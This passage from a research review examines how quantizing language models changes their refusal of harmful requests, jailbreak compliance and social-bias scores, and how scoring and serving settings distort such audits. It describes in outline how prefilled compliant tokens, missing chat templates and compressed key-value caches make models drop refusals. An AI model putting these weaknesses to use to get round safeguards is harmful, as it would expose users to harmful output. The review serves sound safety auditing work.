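The AWQ copy lost 37 points by the judge's count instead of 62, which is still a very large loss. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a sample of answers, and all nine dangerous copies stayed in the same category.

The software column shows a more serious problem. All the baselines ran in Ollama, a program for running GGUF files, while all the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers, a Python library. Banterhearts states that both received the same prompt templates. But Ollama normally wraps a request in the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. Transformers uses the template only if the researcher's code applies it. Without these markers, a chat model may treat the request as text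 to continue, and its refusal training may not take effect. A second judge can't detect this because it reads the same answers.

The quality gains are somewhat suspicious because rounding should not improve a model this much. In both copies, similarity to the reference answers rose by more than 8 points and word overlap by more than 25. Banterhearts attributes the gains to long, fluent answers from a model that has stopped refusing, but according to Kadadekar the quality scores come from a separate set of tests. A change in how the prompts were formatted would explain both the higher scores and the lost refusals. The GPTQ copy of another model, phi-2, most often began its remaining refusals with "answer 1 research and identify", which also looks more like a continued document than a reply.

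Kaya's results for the related Llama-3.2-3B support the same conclusion. In Banterhearts' tests, this model's refusal rate fell 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. Kaya ran the original and both compressed copies in the same program and found that the AWQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) about as often as the original, while the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different AWQ and GPTQ settings, so this is not an exact replication, but it is hard to see how AWQ or GPTQ as such would reduce refusals in one study but not the other.

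Changing only the software probably distorts the comparison less than changing the template. When Kaya sent identical tokens to two programs, their 16-bit compliance rates differed by at most 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) similarly found that changing the software at 16 bits altered fewer decisions than 8-bit quantization did.

The 62-point fall should not count as a measured effect of AWQ until someone runs the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B in Transformers with the same prompts. Some of the other losses are probably real. Banterhearts reports a 19-point loss for Qwen2.5-7B under GPTQ, and Twagirayezu and Mitra also found a loss with that model and method, without changing software.

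### Studies that found little change

The broadest study of standard 4-bit compression is fairly reassuring. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ). A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 answers. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

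Prasad and Pal also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and found that it was a larger risk than compression. At a temperature of 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in the most vulnerable models, even where the average success rate barely changed. An auditor who compares one sampled answer per request from each model could easily mistake this instability for an effect of compression.

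According to the developer's own figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the 16-bit model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the FP8 copy 89.7% and the NVFP4 copy 88.5%. All three complied with between 81.5% and 82.1% of harmless requests.

Averages over several models can make compression look less harmful than it is. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the models together refused 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the refusal rates of four models changed significantly, and not all in the same direction. Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2. Knowing that most models are unaffected helps someone choose a general policy, but an auditor needs results for the particular model being audited.

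### Why one copy changes and another does not

The following table compares the tests of 4-bit weights, leaving out the methods that also train the model.

| Study | Models | 4-bit methods | Who labelled the answers | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues, first version | 2 | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | AI judge, checked against linguists | Safe answers changed by between +0.2 and −8.6 points |
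| Kadadekar | 6 | AWQ, GPTQ, Q4_K_M | Keyword detector and AI judges | AWQ and GPTQ lost 12 to 68 points of refusal, Q4_K_M at most 10 |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | 5 | GPTQ | Keyword detector | Substantial relative losses in 2 models |
| Prasad and Pal | 9 | AWQ | Six AI judges | 7 models no worse, 1 much worse |
| Abbas and colleagues | 8 | NF4 | Keyword detector for harmful requests | Largest loss of refusals 18.5 points |
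| Kaya | 3 | Round-to-nearest and others | AI judge, partly checked by hand | 1 model more compliant, 1 less, 1 unchanged |

How refusals are counted explains some of the spread in results. Keyword detectors look for standard phrases, so they miss more refusals when a compressed copy words them differently. Model size explains little, because models of nearly the same size show changes in opposite directions. The name of the quantization format doesn't explain much either, since AWQ appears in both the most alarming and the most reassuring results.

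Kaya tested whether the particular rounding error matters or only its size, using two models that compression had changed in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original model. Llama-3.2-3B was given 400 jailbreak prompts without any supplied answer tokens, and its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after compression.

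Kaya added altered versions of the 4-bit rounding error to the 16-bit models. One had the opposite sign, and six were random errors of the same size, made by shuffling the real errors or replacing them with noise.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Average of six random errors of the same size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
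| Real error with the opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |

On average, the random errors had almost no effect, unlike the real one, so these models don't simply become more or less compliant whenever something disturbs their weights. The change was also roughly proportional to the size of the real error when Kaya scaled it up or down. Different compression methods leave different errors, so they can change the same model in different ways. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's change and none of Llama's, and Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly.

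The evidence for Llama is a little weaker than it appears from the averages. Two of the three shuffled errors also lowered its compliance, by 6.0 and 7.3 points, so up to a third of the real effect may be a general response to disturbance. The size of Qwen's change is also uncertain. Based on Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which version wrote each answer, the increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.

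A copy that complies with fewer jailbreaks isn't necessarily better at recognising harm. The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. A likelihood check did not reveal the change either. With only half the real rounding error, the model's likelihood for harmless text changed by only 0.005 nats per token, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

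### Refusals with a compressed cache

An auditor who uses the original 16-bit weights may still run a compressed model if the serving software rounds the key-value cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their 1,894 prompts included three collections for testing harmful or wrongly refused requests. They measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. This figure excludes changes from compliance to refusal, so it is not a net change.

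The precision at which refusals collapsed varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, and at 4 bits it complied with 90.3% of the requests it had refused before compression. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, and even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's refusals collapsed at 2 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so the model had broken down in general and any quality check would have caught it. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a perplexity check could miss the safety failure.

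Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the use of a shared scale, which makes rounding coarse when one value is very large. Each key or value in the cache is a list of numbers, and each position in that list is called a channel. If the channels that matter for refusal hold small numbers and share a scale with a channel of very large ones, rounding erases most of their information. To test this, the researchers rounded one layer's cache at a time and found the layer where rounding reversed the most refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits reversed 68.8% of them. The researchers then gave every channel in the most sensitive layer its own scale. If most refusals returned, the shared scale had caused the damage and finer scales were the right repair, but if few returned, it was better to keep that layer's cache at 16 bits. This test identified the right kind of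 repair in all nine main models and one further model, and the repairs restored up to 97% of the lost refusals.

The problem also occurs in ordinary serving software. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one version of vLLM's FP8 cache format and 7.1% with another that stores each number slightly more precisely. An auditor should therefore record the cache format along with the weights, even for the reference model.

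### When the auditor tests only the copy

Of the 400 jailbreak prompts in Kaya's test of a 4-bit Llama, 180 worked on the 16-bit original. On the 4-bit copy, 54 of those 180 failed and 13 others worked. An auditor who found attacks using the copy and then replayed them on the original would rule out the 13 false alarms but still miss 30% of the attacks that work on the original.

An audit of a compressed copy that refuses less often than the original would miss fewer attacks, but the auditor can't tell from the copy alone whether compression increased or decreased refusals. In these studies, bit width, format and likelihood all failed to predict which way refusals changed.

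The best remedy is to run the same prompts on the compressed model and the reference model. If answers flip between refusal and compliance as often as they did for that Llama copy (67 of 400 prompts), an auditor needs to run about 570 prompts on both models. That gives an 80% chance of showing that their compliance rates differ by less than 5 percentage points if the true rates are equal. A hosted interface is enough if the provider serves the reference model at its original precision.

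If an auditor has no access to the reference model, an 8-bit copy is the better choice if it fits in memory. If only 4-bit copies fit, the auditor could test several made by different methods. The six random errors in Kaya's experiment shifted Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points but averaged close to zero, so an average over several copies may be closer to the original than any single copy. No study has tested this with real formats, and the copies would have to differ substantially. Three closely related 4-bit formats of Qwen2.5-3B all raised harmful continuations, by 4.1, 6.2 and 8.0 points, so their average would also have been too high.

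## Tests of social bias and open-ended answers

Tests of social bias, which is stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups of people, combine answers about many groups into one score. Compression often leaves that score almost unchanged while altering many of the individual answers. Much less is known about how compression affects long answers, in which a model can introduce stereotypes unprompted.

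Many of the results come from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Suppose a text describes a man and a woman at an engineering event, and the question is which of them is the engineer. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown", and choosing the man counts as stereotyped. If the text says that the woman is the engineer, "unknown" is wrong.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

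*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with five compressed copies of each, four at 4 bits and one at 8 bits. The roughly 86,000 questions came from 13 datasets, nine with fixed answer options and four with free-text answers. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the average bias scores changed significantly, with no general tendency towards more or less bias.

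Individual answers changed much more often. Even where the average showed no significant change, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test. The share reached 21% on FMT10K, which scores only the last answer in each five-turn conversation. By then, the two versions have had four turns to diverge.

The 21% is also the least certain of these figures, because a safety classifier, LLaMA Guard 3, labeled which answers were biased. Hua and colleagues had an annotator check the classifier's results on three other datasets. The annotator confirmed 64% of the changes it had flagged and found a change in 12% of the pairs it had marked as unchanged. If the same error rates applied to FMT10K, the true share would be about 23%. It could be as low as 13% if the classifier missed no changes in FMT10K.

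The reference model's uncertainty predicts which answers flip. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers. Uncertain answers flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while confident ones flipped less than 2% of the time on most datasets. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models gave almost all their probability to "can't tell", fewer than 1% of answers flipped. Training the models to be less certain led to more flips, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause, although such training may change other things too.

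On BBQ, the scoring method gave "unknown" almost no probability, so the models were in effect choosing between two people, whom they rated almost equally likely. Many of the flips were therefore changes from one near-equal guess to the other.

The 8-bit copies had significantly different average scores in about 2% of cases, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Rounding to 4 bits also changed rankings, moving Qwen2.5-3B from fifth-least biased to least biased on FMT10K. An auditor who compares models using only 4-bit copies may therefore rank them incorrectly.

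### Groups that move in opposite directions

Opposite changes can cancel out across groups as well as across questions. In the compressed copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 points for questions about short people and rose by 7 points for questions about men. If both groups had the same number of questions, their combined score would fall by less than 2 points.

Hua and colleagues also report larger changes, a fall of 14.1 points and a rise of 18.6, which they say occurred in the same model. But their detailed results show the fall in a copy of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and the rise in a copy of the 0.5-billion-weight version. Across all models, the changes for the same two groups were −1.1 and +1.6 points.

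A search through many groups and 50 copies should turn up some extreme values by chance. If a group has 100 questions and 14% of the answers flip at random, the standard deviation of its net change is 3.7 points. The results show that a single group's score may not transfer, but not that compression generally disadvantages men.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found more uniform effects across groups. In tests of four models under seven compression settings, the ranking of gender, race and religion by amount of bias mostly stayed the same. Religion was an exception on BBQ, where its bias score rose significantly. The two studies are compatible because broad categories average over the individual groups in which Hua and colleagues found the largest swings.

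An auditor who makes claims about particular groups needs enough questions for each group. With a flip rate of 14% and an equivalence margin of 5 points, the corrected sample-size formula for equivalence tests gives about 480 per group.

### Less bias or more abstention

A model can give fewer stereotyped answers just by answering "unknown" more often. It can also give more of them by guessing more often, even if it favours the stereotype no more than before.

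Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models of about 4 to 7 billion weights on 12,148 BBQ questions for which "unknown" was always correct. They ran each question five times at five precisions. Stereotyped answers became more common as precision fell, and they conclude that compression brings back stereotypes that training had suppressed. Every valid answer that was neither "unknown" nor stereotyped must have named the person who doesn't fit the stereotype, so their averages also allow another reading.

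| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Person who fits the stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Stereotyped minus other | 11.4 points | 11.5 points |

The 3-bit copies guessed more often, and only about half of the additional guesses were stereotyped. The bias score that Hua and colleagues use for BBQ (last row) hardly changed. The same data therefore show either a 38% rise in stereotyped answers or almost no change in bias, depending on the measure. The rise still matters to anyone about whom the model makes a groundless guess, but it is due more to frequent guessing than to a stronger preference for stereotypes.

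The quantized models also gave more stereotyped answers on some individual questions and fewer on others. Rath and Maliakkal looked at questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts. At 8 bits, fewer than 1% of these questions received at least one stereotyped answer. The share was 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits. But on questions where the 16-bit model had almost always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit copies did so only 70.6% of the time.

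The claim that perplexity misses these changes is too strong. The paper's summary reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but its table lists increases of 2.8%, 4.0% and 10.5%. At 3 bits the increases were between 10% and 83%, which an auditor would notice. However, the size of the increase was a poor guide to which models were damaged most. Mistral-7B had the smallest increase at 3 bits, but its share of newly stereotyped questions was almost three times that of Qwen2.5-7B.

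In other models, compression increased abstention. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested ten small models with five compression settings each. Of the 50 compressed copies, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, and 20 of those 26 also chose "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer.

The largest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B with 8-bit weights and activations. Biased answers fell by 15.1 points, which alone would look like a great improvement, but wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points and correct "unknown" answers by 11.3. Accuracy barely moved, from 43.3% to 42.9%, so the quantized copy must have lost almost 12 points of correct answers on questions that the text answered. In one example, the text identified which of two truck drivers paid with a Black Amex card. Asked who had an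 exclusive credit card, the original model named the wrong driver, and the copy answered that it couldn't tell.

Whether compression increases or decreases biased answers often depends on the wording of the prompt. Paxton and colleagues tested 50 compressed copies with five versions of the prompt, and only 14 copies changed in the same direction under all five. About three would do so if each direction were random, so some of the effects are real, but a result from a single prompt is weak evidence.

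Paxton and colleagues also repeated the questions that the models had originally answered "unknown", this time without that option. The 4-bit copies chose between the two people much as the originals did. Across categories, the correlations between the two versions were at least 0.975, and the typical difference was about 1 point. In these small models, quantization preserved the preference between two people better than the tendency to answer "unknown".

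Quantization can appear to reduce or increase bias depending on the denominator used. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) measures how often models commit to an answer in a test of gender bias, and how many of those answers match a stereotype. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B committed to an answer on 9% of requests, and the 4-bit version on 17%. Stereotyped answers fell from 77% to 62% of the answers given, but rose from about 7% to 10.5% of all requests. An auditor can avoid this confusion by reporting stereotyped answers, other answers and abstentions separately.

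### Measuring probabilities or reading answers

Some bias tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to a version with the groups swapped or the stereotype reversed, without having the model write an answer. A score of 50% means that the model prefers neither. On RedditBias, one such test, a 3-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.7% and the original scored 73.4%, so the copy seemed less biased. On BBQ, where the models had to write an answer, the copy's bias score was 13.0, up from 3.8 for the original.

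Marcuzzi and colleagues found that compression had lowered the probability of both kinds of sentence. They concluded that the copies assigned lower probabilities to language in general and were no fairer. This copy's accuracy on MMLU also fell by 20.5 points. Most of the 8-bit copies stayed close to their originals.

The 4-bit results were mixed. The AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a BBQ bias score of 7.0, significantly above the original's 3.8, while the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.6, slightly below its original's 2.2. In a separate fairness test, models judged from short profiles whether people had a high income, and the test measured the gap between men and women in favourable answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 6.1 points at 16 bits, 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of bit width because the test used only 200 prompts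 and one run.

Compression also made the models write less toxic text. On prompts that asked for toxic content about different groups, the share of toxic answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 88.9% to 76.6% with 4-bit AWQ and to 52.4% with 3-bit AWQ. The more strongly compressed copies followed instructions less well, so part of the drop may come from failing to do what the prompts asked.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

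A multiple-choice question names the groups and offers a safe answer, whereas an open-ended answer may or may not mention a group and can say anything about it. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests of compressed copies of six models. Its main finding is that stereotypes appeared in about 24% to 27% of open-ended answers in all eight languages tested, while refusal and multiple-choice results looked unchanged.

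The underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), shows that the 24% to 27% range comes from a single model, Qwen3.6-27B. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-8B, labelled its answers. Qwen3-8B is a small model from the same family as the one under test.

| Bits per weight | Harmful requests refused | BBQ answers correct | Stereotyped answers, Claude judge | Stereotyped answers, Qwen judge |
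|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 | 97.9% | 97.2% | not run | not run |
| 5.2 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 23.8% | 4.2% |
| 2.8 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| 1.1 | 97.7% | 96.8% | 26.6% | 7.8% |

Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model, which may also give stereotyped answers a quarter of the time. The figure therefore does not show an effect of compression, and the article lacks the comparison needed to support its statement that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased". The data do show that a model can do very well on refusal and multiple-choice tests and still give many stereotyped long answers.

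The trend across the compressed copies is also uncertain. Ferrara says the claim that bias increases with more compression is the less certain one and depends on the judge. Measured bias rose steadily under the Qwen judge, while under the Claude judge it changed little below 3 bits and was much higher throughout. In a check on 160 answers, Claude's labels matched a Gemini model's on 85% of them, but the Qwen judge's labels were uncorrelated with either set, so the steady rise deserves little weight.

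Other results in the paper come closer to measuring the effect of compression. Ferrara compared 8-bit and 2-bit copies of five more models and found no change larger than the margin of error, though the Claude judge labelled only 60 answers per copy. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B continued a text, and Claude found bias in 13.5% of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. The Qwen judge found a larger increase. Very strong compression probably made this model's continuations more biased, but the step from 16 bits to 4 remains untested.

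Ferrara's explanation for the contrast is that training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and choosing "unknown", so the model scores these responses well above the alternatives. Avoiding a stereotype in free text receives less direct training, so a smaller rounding error could change the outcome. This is consistent with the link Hua and colleagues found between uncertainty and flips. But Ferrara did not measure those margins, and without the 16-bit results there is no established increase to explain.

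The labels can be debatable. In one case, a landlord asks for three versions of a message to tenants with unpaid rent, some of whom are students. The Qwen judge marked an answer as stereotyped. The sentence that a second judge picked out acknowledges the financial challenges of student life and advises careful budgeting. The second judge rated 48 answers that the Qwen judge had marked and found no biased content in 10 of them.

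### What to sample in long answers

An audit of long answers needs the reference model's answers to the same prompts, preferably in two sets, so that the difference between the sets shows how much that model's own answers vary. Ferrara drew six answers per prompt, which gives a better estimate of how often a stereotype appears than a single answer. Six answers to one prompt still cover only one situation, so the number of prompts determines how far the result generalises.

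The prompts should cover the languages people will use with the model. By the Claude judge's count, stereotypes became more common with stronger compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention help separate stereotypes from advice the model would give to anyone.

Answer length matters too. Rath and Maliakkal allowed five tokens, which is enough for the letter of an answer choice. Hua and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens in most of their free-text tests and 150 per turn in the conversations, so even their results are weak evidence about a report of several pages. Some models also reason before they answer, and the auditor has to use the same setting for both versions. As scored by the Qwen judge, reasoning roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B.

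Judge models should come from a different model family, and people should check a sample of their labels, including answers labeled harmless. Auditors should count refusals and unusable answers separately. Marcuzzi and colleagues removed empty answers and refusals before calculating their scores, and found that compression made models fail to answer more often. When such answers are removed, the compressed copy's score is based on fewer prompts, possibly the easier ones.

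If 21% of long answers flip, as on FMT10K, an auditor needs to run about 720 prompts on both models for a margin of 5 points, by the sample-size formula. The 1,655 conversations that Hua and colleagues used give an overall margin of just over 3 points. To make a claim about each of ten groups with a 5-point margin, the auditor would need about 7,200 prompts.

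## Scoring and serving settings that look like compression effects

A test score depends on the scoring method and the serving software as well as on the model. If either differs for the compressed copy, the auditor will see a difference in scores that has nothing to do with what the model can or will do.

### Errors that depend on precision

Abbas and colleagues write the measured change in a score as a sum:

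$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

The instrument is whatever turns answers into scores, such as a keyword detector, and the last term is the change in its error between the two precisions. For a refusal detector, let *π* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector recognises, and *c* the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. The measured refusal rate is then

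$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Suppose a 16-bit model refuses 80% of requests, and the detector recognises 80% of its refusals and wrongly marks 10% of its other answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 66%. The table shows the rates the auditor would measure for three possible 4-bit copies.

| Copy's true refusal rate | Copy's refusals that the detector recognises | Measured rate | True change | Measured change |
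|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 59% | −10 points | −7 points |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 0 | −16 |
| 85% | 70% | 61% | +5 | −5 |

In the first row, the detector has the same error rates for both models, and the measured change is the true change multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1, here 0.7. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for any imperfect detector that does better than guessing, so equal error rates can shrink a change but can't reverse it. In the other rows, the detector recognises a smaller share of the copy's refusals because of how they are worded. The measured refusal rate therefore drops sharply when the true rate hasn't changed, or drops even though the true rate has risen.

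### Refusals checked by people

Abbas and colleagues looked for such errors in their eight small models, which have 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They compressed the models with LLM.int8() and NF4, both built into the Transformers library.

Their first refusal detector searched the first 200 characters of each answer for 30 phrases. On 90 answers that two people had labelled, it recognised only a third of the refusals. It missed refusals from one model family because their curly apostrophes didn't match the phrases, and it missed some others because they came after a long preamble. The sample deliberately included many of these cases, so the detector did better on the full set of answers. A corrected version recognised 80% of the refusals in the sample.

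With the corrected detector, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits, averaged over the models. Abbas and colleagues then sorted all 12,480 answers into four groups, according to whether the detector found a refusal and whether a safety classifier found harm. The human labels gave an estimate of how many answers in each group were real refusals and how many were harmful. This is their breakdown of the 4.7 points:

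| What replaced the lost refusals | Points |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2.6 |
| Harmless answers that were not refusals | 1.0 |
| Refusals that the detector missed | 1.1 |

When they used a different classifier, WildGuard, to form the groups, the rise in harmful answers came to 3.0 points.

These estimates assume that within each group, the human labels describe 16-bit and 4-bit answers equally well, which excludes part of the error the researchers were looking for. If harmful answers were 2.6 points rarer at 4 bits than at 16 bits in every group, the estimated rise would disappear. Only 51 of the labelled answers came from those two precisions, and the estimate of this difference from them ranges from −23 to +31 points. The direction of the change is more certain, because WildGuard's refusal labels and the corrected detector agreed on it in all eight models.

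The limit on answer length can also affect the count. Kaya stopped answers at 128 tokens, and 85% of the answers from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many opened like a refusal, started to comply and then broke off. The AI judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off answers but only 12.9% of the complete ones. This probably explains much of the gap between the rise in harmful continuations measured by the judge (6.2 points) and by the human labels (19.4 points). The rise remained when Kaya tripled the limit for 150 of the prompts, so the limit did not create it.

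### One set of answers, several scores

Even a two-choice test leaves room for different scoring rules. On HaluEval, Abbas and colleagues scored the same 16-bit and 4-bit versions of SmolLM2-1.7B in four ways:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of each answer | +9.8 points |
| Total log-probability of each answer | +0.8 (not significant) |
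| Letter of the answer, with the correct one listed first | −13.6 |
| Letter of the answer, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

The first two rules score each answer separately as a continuation of the question. One uses the answer's total log-probability, which favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total. The other averages over tokens, which removes that advantage. The remaining two rules list the answers as A and B and check which letter the model assigns the higher probability.

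The copy lost only about 1 point when the correct answer came second, as can be calculated from the last two rows. Nearly half of the 13.6-point loss was therefore due to a weaker preference for whichever answer came first. Such preferences can be extreme in small models. The 16-bit SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Rounding to 4 bits strengthened the preference for the first position in five of the eight models and weakened it in the other three.

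Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured with letters and those measured with continuations had a correlation of only 0.10. Noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77, so the two methods measure different things. The continuation rules also agreed poorly with one another. The average rule found significant 4-bit changes on HaluEval in six models, but none of the six was confirmed by both of the other continuation rules tested. Abbas and colleagues tested only very small models and don't know whether the problem shrinks in larger ones.

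Tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy have a similar problem. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, SmolLM2-135M's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose by 0.154 at 4 bits. But the model could barely tell the two answers apart at either precision, and its share of "yes" answers had fallen from 58% to 19%. After Abbas and colleagues corrected for that shift, the error was slightly lower than before.

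When a model writes out its solution, the test software has to find the final answer in the text. One rule might accept only a number after a set phrase, while another takes the last number it finds. Singh changed the extraction rule for one 16-bit model, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. In a small exploratory test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh also found that changing the test software's settings flipped between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many items as the average quantized copy did, with the extraction rule having the largest effect.

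Scoring the original and compressed models with the same rule removes most of the difference between their scores. Some may remain if the rule is strict, because a compressed model that stops writing the required phrase would lose points even if its mathematics were as good as before.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each step rounds back to 100. If the two small numbers are added first, the sum is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch, which is the group of requests it processes together.

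Thinking Machines' 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* names changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. A server that receives the same set of requests produces the same results, but the number of other users keeps changing, and the batch size changes with it. Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a smaller model to do a job that normally took 26.

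The effect on benchmark scores can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the 12 runs.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32 bits | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32 bits |
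|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Scores varied most for the first two models, which write long chains of reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run. For the first model, this is 13 points on AIME and 1.5 points on MATH500. An auditor who tests the original on one server and the copy on another could therefore see the copy score a point or two lower on 500 problems even if compression had no effect. The length of that model's answers to the same AIME problem also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, so longer reasoning on a handful of problems is weak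 evidence of a compression effect.

### Batches and padding at 8 bits

Some compressed copies are far more sensitive than their originals to how items are batched. Abbas and colleagues put 500 HaluEval items into different batches and counted how many of each model's choices changed. At most 0.6% changed at 16 bits, compared with 0.8% to 6.4% under LLM.int8(), depending on the model. In two of the six models tested, rearranging the batch changed more choices than going from 16 to 8 bits did.

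Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to the same length, had a similar effect. It changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit models' choices even when the models received the items one at a time.

LLM.int8() rounds the activations, so a tiny difference can grow into a full rounding step. For example, 2.499 rounds to 2 and 2.501 rounds to 3. This sensitivity disappeared when Abbas and colleagues kept the activations at 16 bits. NF4, which rounds only the weights, did not have it.

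Request order affected average refusal rates less than individual results. For SmolLM2-1.7B, shuffling 520 harmful requests changed 35 of the 8-bit copy's refusal labels, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The 8-bit copy still refused more often than the 16-bit model, by 9.2 percentage points in the original order and 10.0 in the shuffled order.

### Sampling temperature beside quantization

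Most services draw tokens at random, and this changes about as many individual safety labels as 4-bit rounding does. Kaya measured both on 562 harmful requests at a temperature of 0.7, with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer supplied:

| Requests whose label differed between | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the 16-bit model | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run | 18.1% | 19.4% |

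Quantization added 3.0 and 0.5 points, and either increase could be chance.

This doesn't mean that quantization is harmless. Random draws change labels in both directions, and their effect on the average shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Kaya measured a 6.2-point rise in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations at temperature zero. That rise is a shift in the average, which more prompts would make clearer.

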